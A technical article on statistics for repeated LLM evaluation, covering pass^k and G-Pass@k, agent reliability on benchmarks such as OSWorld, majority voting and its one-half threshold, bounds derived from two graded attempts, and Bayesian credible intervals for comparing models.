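The item with eight successes in ten attempts scores 0.022 if all eight attempts drawn must succeed, 17/45 (0.378) if at least seven must, and 1 if at least six must, because only two of the ten attempts failed. Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, which for k = 16 averages the scores for requiring at least 9, 10 and so on up to 16 successes.

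Each model made 48 attempts at every problem in LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems in mathematics, and the measure was calculated at k = 16. Qwen2.5-72B led Mistral Large by 47.3% to 39.4% when half of the attempts had to succeed, but Mistral Large led by 32.9% to 29.0% when all of them had to. Both models are old, but their scores show that a ranking by "stability" can depend on how many of the attempts must succeed.

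Liu and colleagues also varied the number of attempts, n, from 16 to 240 for two models. Estimates at k = 16 fluctuated a lot when n was small, so they recommend making at least 3k attempts. The extra attempts reduce noise, not bias, since the estimate is unbiased for any n of at least k, though the paper explains the recommendation in terms of how well one distribution approximates another.

### Always, sometimes and never solved

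An average over items doesn't show which tasks an agent can be trusted with. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts tasks by whether the agent solved them on every attempt, on some attempts or on none. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% every time. That leaves about 42% that it solved only sometimes and 22% that it never solved.

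To learn what makes agents unreliable, they changed one condition at a time and compared results on the same tasks. Their first test, McNemar's, counts the tasks that become always solved (g) and the tasks that stop being always solved (l), and calculates

χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

If an intervention gained 30 tasks and lost 10, the test statistic would be 10, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This test ignores a task that improves from one success in three attempts to two. The second test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, detects such changes by ranking the differences in the number of successes per task. Pairing also reveals regressions, whereas a small rise in pass^k could hide many tasks that got worse.

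The table gives pass^3 for the three strongest models under different conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Clarified instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |
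| Up to five retries, told only that the run failed | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

Clarifying the instructions helped all three models, though for Kimi only the rise in successes per task was significant. The researchers used the grading scripts to write the clarifications, so some of the apparent unreliability came from original instructions that omitted what the grader would check. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent will sometimes choose the wrong one.

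The scores in the last three rows describe a different system from the original agent working alone. The plans drew on earlier runs and on knowledge of which had succeeded, and the retries relied on someone knowing that a run had failed. A company could use such methods if it had that information.

Removing randomness by setting temperature to 0 and using arithmetic that did not depend on batch size raised pass^3 for two smaller models, from 0.125 to 0.180 and from 0.152 to 0.205, but lowered it for a third, from 0.222 to 0.166. Making an agent more deterministic pushes each item's success probability p towards either 0 or 1, so pass^3 can rise or fall. A fully deterministic agent in a fixed environment would have the same pass^3 as pass^1. All three models still had a gap between the two, so something other than the random draws must have varied.

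Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on long professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made five attempts at each of 87 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, for a pass^5 of 13.8%. Its mean success rate was 19.3%. The other 12 tasks therefore averaged about two passes in five attempts, and most of them failed more than once.

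Which items end up in the "always solved" group depends partly on luck. An item with p = 0.9 has only a 59% chance of being solved on all five attempts. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the tasks in a separate set of runs, 46% of them moved between pass, partial credit and fail, compared with 25% of the 87 tasks in the first set.

### A score that can only fall

Pass^k falls as k grows for any item with p strictly between 0 and 1, so some fall is expected. A model with p = 0.95 on every problem would drop by more than half at k = 16, to 0.44, yet Liu and colleagues treat drops of more than 50% at that k as a sign of serious instability.

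The size of the fall shows how unevenly an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If GPT-4o had had the same success probability, 0.61, on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been 0.02. If it had always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would have stayed at 0.61. Its actual pass^8 was just under 0.25, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others. As k grows, pass^k levels off at the share of items that the model always solves (p = 1).

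The choice of k is also arbitrary, and it can decide which model wins. The table shows the multi-turn results of *Bank-World*.

| Model | Mean success rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |

Opus leads on one attempt, while Sol leads at every larger k. The pass^8 figures amount to only two of the 25 tasks for Opus and five for Sol, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, an evaluator who reported only one column could determine which model appeared better by choosing the column.

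The best reply is to publish the whole curve, or n and c for every item so that readers can calculate it. A company can also choose k to suit its own use, such as the number of times a request typically recurs before anyone reviews the agent's work. It can then calculate the success rate per attempt, p, that it needs. For example, a 90% chance of eight successes in a row requires p of about 0.987.

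### When the grader rejects correct work

Pass^k is very sensitive to a grader that sometimes rejects correct work. Suppose an agent is perfect but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of its attempts at random. Its mean success rate is 0.98, but its pass^8 is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, and its pass^20 is about 0.67. A reader could easily mistake the grader's errors for unreliability in the agent.

How much errors lower the score depends on whether they recur on the same items. If the same 2% arises because the answer key is wrong for one item in fifty, the perfect agent scores 0.98 at every k. Errors that vary between attempts compound as k grows. They might come from an ambiguous instruction, or from a grader that accepts one correct format and rejects another. Running the grader again on the same output would not necessarily reveal them. Sediqin and colleagues did this five times per task and got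 identical verdicts, but that doesn't show that the grader would accept a correct answer worded differently.

Such faults are common enough to matter. Yao and colleagues read 40 failures from one run of the 115 retail tasks and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If such faults had occurred at random in 4 of every 115 attempts, a perfect agent's pass^8 would have been about 0.75. Faults were more common in the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably raise consistency, as one would expect if many of the faults caused the same failure on every attempt.

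Evaluators can reduce the effect of false rejections by reading the failures on items that the agent nearly always solves. There are usually few of these failures, and each has a large effect. With 16 attempts, one failure halves an item's estimated pass^8. If a sample of failures gives a false-rejection rate r, and rejections are random and equally likely on every item, dividing the score by (1 − r)ᵏ corrects for them. Random false acceptances hardly affect pass^k, because the grader would have to accept a wrong answer k times. But they do inflate pass@k. An agent that always fails would have a pass@8 of 0.15 if the grader wrongly accepted 2% of its attempts.

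### Erratic failure and consistent failure

An item with seven successes in eight attempts and an item with none both contribute 0 to pass^8, but the difference matters to anyone deploying the agent. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of request, a company can send those requests to a person, whereas intermittent failures are harder to guard against.

Reporting the mean success rate alongside pass^k helps show whether a low pass^k comes from tasks the agent never solves or from tasks it solves only sometimes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the mean success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent solves each task either every time or never, and lower if it solves some tasks only sometimes.

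Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes directly. For each item they calculate (2c/n − 1)², which is 1 if every attempt has the same outcome, whether success or failure, and 0 if half succeed. They then average over items. The table shows both measures for the three models from the earlier example, which all succeed on 60% of attempts, and for a fourth, Model D, which always solves four of the ten items and never solves the other six.

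| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| pass^5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| pass^5 divided by mean success rate | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

Models C and D have the same pass^5, but Model C sometimes solves the six items that Model D never solves. Both consistency measures distinguish the two models, though neither should be used alone. Both rate Model D higher even though it succeeds on fewer attempts, and an agent that failed every task would get a perfect score for outcome consistency.

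Outcome consistency is also a plug-in estimate, and with few attempts it is too high on average. An item with p = 0.5 should score 0, but its expected score from five attempts is 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure and are often lopsided.

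## Counting the majority answer

Someone without an answer key can ask a model the same mathematics question forty times but still has to give one answer. A majority vote picks the most common answer, which doesn't require a grader. Evaluators need an answer key only to measure how often that answer is correct.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Earlier methods of choosing among responses relied on a second model trained to judge or rank solutions, but voting needed no extra training or human labels. Wang and colleagues expected it to work because several lines of reasoning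 often lead to the correct answer, whereas faulty reasoning is less likely to lead to the same wrong one.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single response and 74.4% with the vote. The gain was 12.5 points on AQuA, another arithmetic benchmark, but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. The single responses were sampled at temperature 0 and the votes at temperature 0.7, so these differences mix the effects of voting and temperature. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its response did not help, and the best such scheme scored 74.1% on GSM8K.

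PaLM is long out of date. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with more capable models, the gains from majority voting level off early and sometimes reverse as the number of votes grows.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, and for arithmetic they took the first number after "The answer is" as the answer. Two essays or programs rarely match word for word, so a vote count needs a rule for when two are equivalent.

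### The threshold at one half

The effect of voting is easiest to work out for questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no. Suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p. Three votes give the correct answer if all three attempts succeed, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

three-vote success = 3p² − 2p³

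Subtracting p, the success probability of a single attempt, shows what the two extra attempts achieve:

gain = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The gain is positive when p is between 1/2 and 1, negative when p is between 0 and 1/2, and zero when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. The largest gain is 9.6 percentage points, when p is about 0.79, and the largest loss is the same size, when p is about 0.21.

Further votes push each item in the same direction. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, sets out the exact effect of adding two votes to an odd number of existing ones. They can change the result only if the leading answer is ahead by a single vote and both new votes go against it. Starting from 2m + 1 votes, the success probability therefore changes by

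C(2m + 1, m + 1) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1)

When m = 0, this is the gain from three votes. Its sign depends on 2p − 1, and for any p other than 0, 1/2 and 1, the steps get smaller as votes are added. Adding one vote to an odd number makes no difference on average if a coin toss settles ties.

As the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, so the majority vote becomes almost certain to be right on items with p above one half and wrong on items with p below it. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, known as his jury theorem, in 1785. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts that he used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part. His argument assumes that voters are right more often than not, which may be true of a language model on only some items of a benchmark.

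### Same average, opposite results

A model could have a mean success rate of 0.6 on each of two yes-or-no benchmarks, one where every item has p = 0.6 and another where half of the items have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3.

| Number of votes | Accuracy if every item has p = 0.6 | Accuracy if half have p = 0.9 and half p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.577 |
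| 25 | 0.846 | 0.509 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.500 |

On the mixed benchmark, taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy on the easy items from 0.9 to 0.972 and lowers it on the hard ones from 0.3 to 0.216, so overall accuracy falls slightly. With many votes, the model gets all of the easy half right and all of the hard half wrong.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. If 60% of the items have p = 0.9 and 40% have p = 0.3, accuracy goes from 0.660 with one vote to 0.670 with three, returns to 0.660 with five and then falls toward 0.600. It falls because accuracy on the easy items is soon close to 1 and can barely rise further, while accuracy on the hard items keeps dropping.

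Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analysed such mixtures of easy and hard items and found the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on high-school physics questions. They also derived a formula for the best number of votes. For the 60–40 mixture it gives about 2.6, and three is indeed the best odd number. (The conditions printed in their main theorem would have this mixture improve with every added vote, which the arithmetic contradicts.)

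### Winning with fewer than half the votes

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.3 and gives each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.07. The correct answer is more than four times as likely as any wrong answer, so with enough votes it will almost certainly win. Even three votes raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.348 if ties are settled at random. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer every time it failed, three votes would lower the chance to 0.216, and adding more votes would push it toward 0.

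In the limit of many votes, the vote is right on an item if the correct answer is the model's most frequent one. This is always the case when p is above one half, and it can be the case when p is below one half. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that, for any number of votes, choosing the most frequent answer is at least as accurate as requiring more than half of the votes.

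The difference can be large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model's mean success rate was about 27%, and it succeeded more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The vote was correct on 45%, because on a further 25% the correct answer got less than half of the votes but more than any wrong answer. At least one attempt succeeded on 88% of the problems, so on about 43% the model found the correct answer but a wrong answer won the vote. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts, so more attempts would have made little difference.

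How quickly a vote settles depends on the most frequent answer's lead over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a lower bound. If g is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, A is the number of possible answers and k is the number of votes, the most frequent answer wins with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · exp(−k g² / 2)

In the example with ten wrong answers, the lead g is 0.23, and 200 votes are enough for a 95% chance of winning. With a lead of 0.05, the bound requires more than 4,200 votes. The bound is cautious, so fewer votes are often enough, but the number needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks.

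Voting therefore works best when a model's wrong answers differ from one another, as Wang and colleagues expected. When the wrong answers coincide, as Model C's did in the earlier example, the same number of correct attempts can lose the vote.

### What two graded attempts reveal

Evaluators can find out whether voting would help without running a large vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much they can establish from two graded attempts per item. The analysis covers questions with two possible answers and assumes that attempts on the same item are independent.

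The evaluator counts the items on which both attempts were correct, exactly one was, or neither was. Let μ be the mean success rate and ν the probability that both attempts succeed, averaged over items. Since both attempts at an item succeed with probability p², ν is the average of p². The pair table is then:

| Result of two attempts | Probability | Every item at p = 0.6 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 |
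|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | ν | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Exactly one correct | 2(μ − ν) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Both wrong | 1 − 2μ + ν | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The two benchmarks have the same mean success rate, but their pair tables differ because two attempts at the same item agree more often when the success probability p varies more between items.

Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3p² − 2p³, or 3ν − 2m₃, where m₃ is the average of p³. Two attempts do not reveal m₃, but they do limit it. The expressions p(p − a)² and (1 − p)(p − b)² are never negative for p between 0 and 1, so their averages cannot be negative either. Setting a = ν/μ and b = (μ − ν)/(1 − μ) gives the tightest limits:

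ν²/μ ≤ m₃ ≤ ν − (μ − ν)²/(1 − μ)

Substituting these into 3ν − 2m₃ gives the bounds on three-vote accuracy:

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) ≤ three-vote accuracy ≤ 3ν − 2ν²/μ

When every item has p = 0.6, both bounds equal 0.648, so the pair table gives the exact answer. For the mixed benchmark, the bounds are 0.563 and 0.675, and the true value is 0.594. The pair table alone cannot narrow this range, because benchmarks with the same pair table can reach either bound. If 36% of the items had p = 1 and 64% had p = 0.375, three votes would give 0.563. If 80% had p = 0.75 and 20% had p = 0, three votes would give 0.675.

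A majority vote over three attempts is certain to be more accurate than a single attempt if the lower bound is above μ. This happens exactly when items with one correct and one wrong attempt are more than twice as common as items with two wrong attempts, which an evaluator can check from the table. When every item has p = 0.6, the shares are 0.48 and 0.16, so a gain is certain. On the mixed benchmark they are 0.30 and 0.25, so the condition fails and voting could either help or hurt.

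The table also gives an upper bound on the effect of voting. Taking the majority of three attempts changes an item's success probability by at most p(1 − p), which is half the chance that exactly one of two attempts is correct. Three-vote accuracy therefore differs from the mean success rate by at most half the share of items with exactly one correct attempt out of two.

We learn much less from two attempts about the effect of many votes. The mixed benchmark's pair table is compatible with a limit anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. For example, 30% of the items might always succeed, 10% might never succeed, and the other 60% might have p very close to one half. Moving those 60% from just below one half to just above it would barely change the pair table, but a large vote would then get them right instead of wrong, which would raise the limit from 0.3 to 0.9.

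Liu tested the method on two sets of yes-or-no judgements. In QQP the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. Two set-ups, chosen in advance on other data, each had 6,144 pairs of attempts. A subset of 1,024 items also had a third attempt, which let Liu compare the guaranteed gain with an observed one.

| | QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | QNLI, Phi-4-mini |
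|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 2,868 | 3,665 |
| Exactly one correct | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Both wrong | 966 | 709 |
| Guaranteed gain from three votes, at 95% confidence | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| Observed gain from three votes | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |

Both set-ups meet the two-to-one condition. The observed gains are several times the guaranteed gains, because the guarantee allows for sampling error and for the least favourable way that p could vary across items.

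Both set-ups used temperature 2, which makes answers vary more and leaves more errors for voting to correct. A set-up with a larger gain from voting can still be less accurate overall. The QNLI set-up, which also varied the wording of the question at random, scored 81.2% with three votes, while a single attempt with one plain wording scored 84.3% on the same items. On a larger QQP sample, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased the five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points but lowered single-attempt accuracy by about 5 points, so voting recovered only about half of the loss.

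At the other extreme, two attempts by Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 differed on only 0.6% of the QNLI items. Ignoring sampling error, a majority vote over three attempts could change accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. An evaluator could therefore rule out a worthwhile gain without running the vote.

Voting can also reverse the ranking of two models. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 trailed Llama at temperature 0.2 by 0.86 points with one attempt but led by 1.04 points with five votes. Anyone who plans to use a vote should therefore compare models at the number of votes they will use.

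The guarantee also holds for questions with many possible answers, because a correct answer with more than half of the votes always wins. But the correct answer can also win with a smaller share, so the upper bound no longer holds.

### Many small losses and a few large gains

Average accuracy does not show how voting affects individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models without extended reasoning attempted each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. The paper then compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts with that of a single attempt.

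| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Majority-vote accuracy, 64 attempts | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. This is possible because, with many votes, accuracy on a question that the model answers correctly with probability p falls by only p if the majority answer is wrong, and p is often small in those cases. If the majority answer is right, accuracy rises by 1 − p. With four options, the correct answer can win with p just above one quarter, so the gain can reach almost 75 points. It can lose only if p is below one half, so the loss cannot exceed about 50 points.

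The share of harmed questions counts every loss equally, so a question whose chance of success falls from 2% to 0% counts as much as one that loses 47 points. On average, voting raised the chance of success on a question of this kind by 2.7 points with Qwen and 4.0 with Llama. The shares of 56.6% and 65.7% are better read as a reason not to assume that more votes make the answer to any particular hard question more reliable.

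Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151, where voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% and 65.6% of questions for the two models. Qwen's average on those 151 was 0.318 with or without voting, so its overall gain came from the 47, which were easier. Llama's mean success rate was barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The results come from one benchmark, whose wrong options are meant to be tempting. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering, even at the highest limit the budget allowed.

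*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds a similar pattern in eight combinations of model and dataset. Voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. We would largely expect this from the threshold at one half, because the analysis sorts questions by the model's own success rate.

If a system could tell which questions voting would harm, it could answer those with a single attempt. Using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy to 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same attempts were used to pick the number of votes and to measure the resulting accuracy.

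Bahuguna tested whether agreement could replace the answer key. The system made eight attempts and returned the most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise, it held a vote over 64 attempts. Accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, both about a tenth of a percentage point lower than when the system always voted over 64 attempts. None of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better.

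The design partly explains this result. The system always returns the winner of a vote, and an answer with six of the first eight votes will usually win among 64 as well. The rule therefore had little chance to change the outcome, though it saved about a third of the attempts. A rule that sometimes used a single attempt instead would also have needed a reliable signal of correctness, and agreement was not one. When the leading answer had at least 75% of all the votes, it was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

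### Overriding the vote

A system can also take a majority vote and then look for reasons to overrule it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Before any overruling, the vote over 16 attempts was correct 78.4% of the time on average.

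Picking a different answer from the same 16 attempts can correct a wrong vote only if one of those attempts is right. That was true for 43% of the wrong votes, so even a perfect judge could not have corrected the other 57%. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports a similar range for votes over five attempts by small models, with the correct answer among the five in 42% to 67% of the cases where voting did harm. In 80% to 90% of all the harmful votes, the winning answer came from at most two of the five attempts.

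Ma and Zhang therefore gathered eight more answers to each question and replaced the winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs the model wrote, or from another model. They count rescues, in which a wrong answer becomes right, separately from regressions, in which a right answer becomes wrong. With R rescues and D regressions among N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N.

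The table shows the net change in percentage points, averaged over models or pairs of models.

| Source of the eight new answers | 5 of 8 must agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

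More reasoning by the same model almost never overturned the vote. When the vote was wrong, the eight new attempts usually did not agree on an answer, and in 31% of cases at least five of them repeated the same wrong answer. This is expected when the new attempts come from the same distribution.

Programs did better. Requiring five programs to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The net gains are close, but only the five-program rule changed right answers to wrong ones, which matters to a user who would rather keep an existing error than introduce a new one. These rates come from small counts. When all eight programs had to agree, they overruled the vote on only eight different questions, so the absence of regressions does not show that such overrides are safe.

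Adding a more accurate second model produced large gains, but no measurable improvement over using that model alone. With Qwen3-30B as the second model and five votes required, R1-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a plain vote over Qwen3-30B's own eight answers scored 84.0% without R1-8B's 16 attempts. Combining gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B did not clearly beat Qwen3-30B alone either.

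## Reporting the average success rate with its uncertainty

Pass@k, pass^k and the majority vote all score an item by something other than the share of its attempts that succeeded. Some researchers think evaluators should instead report the mean success rate with an interval around it, and stop ranking models by pass@k, because such rankings are unstable when there are few attempts.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Don't Pass@k*, using Bayesian statistics. The evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before any attempts, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. By default they use a uniform prior, under which every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After c successes in n attempts, the posterior for one item has

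mean m = (c + 1) / (n + 2) and variance m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

Eight successes in ten attempts give a posterior mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. For a benchmark of M items, the estimated success rate is the average of the items' posterior means, and its variance is the sum of their variances divided by M². When M is large, the posterior for the success rate is close to a normal distribution, so 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate give a 95% credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate lies inside this interval with 95% probability.

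The method also handles partial credit. With J possible grades, the prior becomes a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over several categories instead of two. The estimated probability of a grade that occurred nⱼ times is (nⱼ + 1)/(n + J), and the evaluator decides how much each grade is worth. If ten attempts at an item earn five full marks, three half marks and two zeros, the estimated average score is 6/13 + ½ · 4/13, or 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.65.

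### The same ranking as the plain average

For right-or-wrong grades, let a be the ordinary mean success rate, the average of c/n over items. Averaging (c + 1)/(n + 2) over the items gives

posterior mean = 1/(n + 2) + [n/(n + 2)] · a

Both 1/(n + 2) and n/(n + 2) are the same for every model that makes n attempts per item, and n/(n + 2) is positive, so a model with a higher average always has a higher posterior mean. The Bayesian calculation therefore ranks models in the same order as the average does, but adds the interval.

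The equivalence fails if models make different numbers of attempts. A model that succeeds on all four attempts per item gets a posterior mean of 0.83, while one that succeeds on 90% of 80 attempts gets 0.89.

This example also shows a weakness of the uniform prior when attempts are few. Suppose a model solves 30 items four times out of four. The 95% credible interval for its success rate runs from 0.78 to 0.88, although the model has never failed. Thirty separate uniform priors amount to a strong belief that the average is near one half (between 0.40 and 0.60, with 95% probability), and four attempts per item are too few to outweigh it. Hariri and colleagues give a remedy in their appendix. They multiply the posterior standard deviation by (n + 2)/n to get an error for the plain average. Here the average is 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is easier to believe.

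To compare two models, they divide the gap between the posterior means by the square root of the summed variances. A result of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the order is right. They also offer a simpler rule, declaring no winner while the intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than a direct two-sided test at the 5% level. If both models have the same standard deviation, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap is 3.9 standard deviations, whereas the direct test requires 2.8.

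### How soon a ranking settles

Hariri and colleagues first tested the measures on simulated models with known success probabilities. They represented each of eleven models as a set of 30 biased coins, one per question, with mean success rates from 0.23 to 0.73 across the models. They simulated up to 80 attempts per question and compared each measure's ranking of the models with the true one, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. As attempts increased, the ranking by average success rate approached the true ranking much faster than the rankings by pass@k, pass^k or G-Pass@k did.

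Ranking models with similar true success rates still took many attempts. Two of the simulated models had true rates of 0.608 and 0.621. Comparing their average success rates gave the right order 84% of the time with 80 attempts per question, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts.

The tests on real models used four sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Each of 20 open models attempted every problem 80 times, for a total of 192,000 attempts and 7,445 hours of GPU time. The researchers used the ranking by average success rate over all 80 attempts as their reference. They then resampled the attempts 100,000 times and recorded how many attempts it took before a ranking of eleven of the models matched the reference and kept matching it as attempts were added.

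| Benchmark | Ranking by average | Best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 attempts | about 69.5 attempts |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 attempts | about 48.5 attempts |

On the two AIME sets, rankings by pass@k often failed to settle within 80 attempts. Rankings by average success rate did better, but they didn't always settle on AIME 2025, and with all 20 models they failed to settle in some resamples on every benchmark. The number of attempts needed depends heavily on how close the models are in performance. On AIME 2025, the ranking of one group of five models took about three attempts on average to settle, and that of another group took 72.

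An exact match is a demanding standard, since a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as a failure. By Kendall's tau, the average already agreed with the reference at above 0.90 after ten attempts on all four benchmarks. Credible intervals show which of the remaining differences to ignore. Even after 80 attempts, the 20 models occupied only 11 distinct places on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the others. (The procedure compares only neighbours in the ranking, so the first and last models in a long tie may still differ clearly.)

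### Why larger k makes rankings noisier

To see where the instability comes from, suppose one model has p = 0.5 on each of 30 items, another has p = 0.6, and both make eight attempts per item. The last column gives the true gap divided by the standard error of the measured gap. The larger this ratio, the more likely the better model is to score higher.

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in standard errors |
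|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.500 | 0.600 | 2.2 |
| pass@4 | 0.938 | 0.974 | 1.5 |
| pass^4 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 1.7 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.3 |
| pass^8 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.5 |

At k = 8, both models solve nearly every task at least once and almost none every time, so these results do little to distinguish them. In about 87% of such evaluations, both models would score exactly 100% on pass@8.

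Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for a single item. The estimate is an average over all groups of k attempts, and the variance of an average is the average covariance between pairs of its terms. Two groups that share r attempts contain 2k − r different attempts between them, so both consist entirely of successes with probability p²ᵏ⁻ʳ. For two groups with no attempts in common, that probability would be p²ᵏ. The covariance is the difference, and weighting it by how often two randomly chosen groups share r attempts gives

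variance = Σᵣ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ)

where r runs from 1 to k. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k, because that estimate is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only failures.

For k = 8 and n = 10, any two groups share at least six attempts. They share exactly six with probability 28/45, seven with probability 16/45 and all eight with probability 1/45. At p = 0.8 the variance is 0.090, which gives the standard deviation of 0.30 in the earlier example of eight successes in ten. The mean success rate on the same item has a standard deviation of 0.13.

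### An error of zero that means little

Both variances depend on p, which the evaluator doesn't know, so c/n is usually substituted for it. If an item has no successes, its estimated pass@10 and the standard error are then both 0. That zero error is misleading, because an item with p = 0.139 has a true pass@10 of 0.78 and still fails all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. The same problem occurs when every attempt succeeds.

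The uniform prior avoids the false zero. After 20 failures and no successes, it gives p an estimate of 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.043. For pass@k, Fang and colleagues are more cautious and report a worst-case margin of error, calculated as if every item had the value of p at which the variance is largest.

The false zeros matter little for the mean success rate when the evaluator averages over many items. Substituting c/n for p makes p(1 − p) too small on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the error formula corrects this bias exactly, but requires at least two attempts per item.

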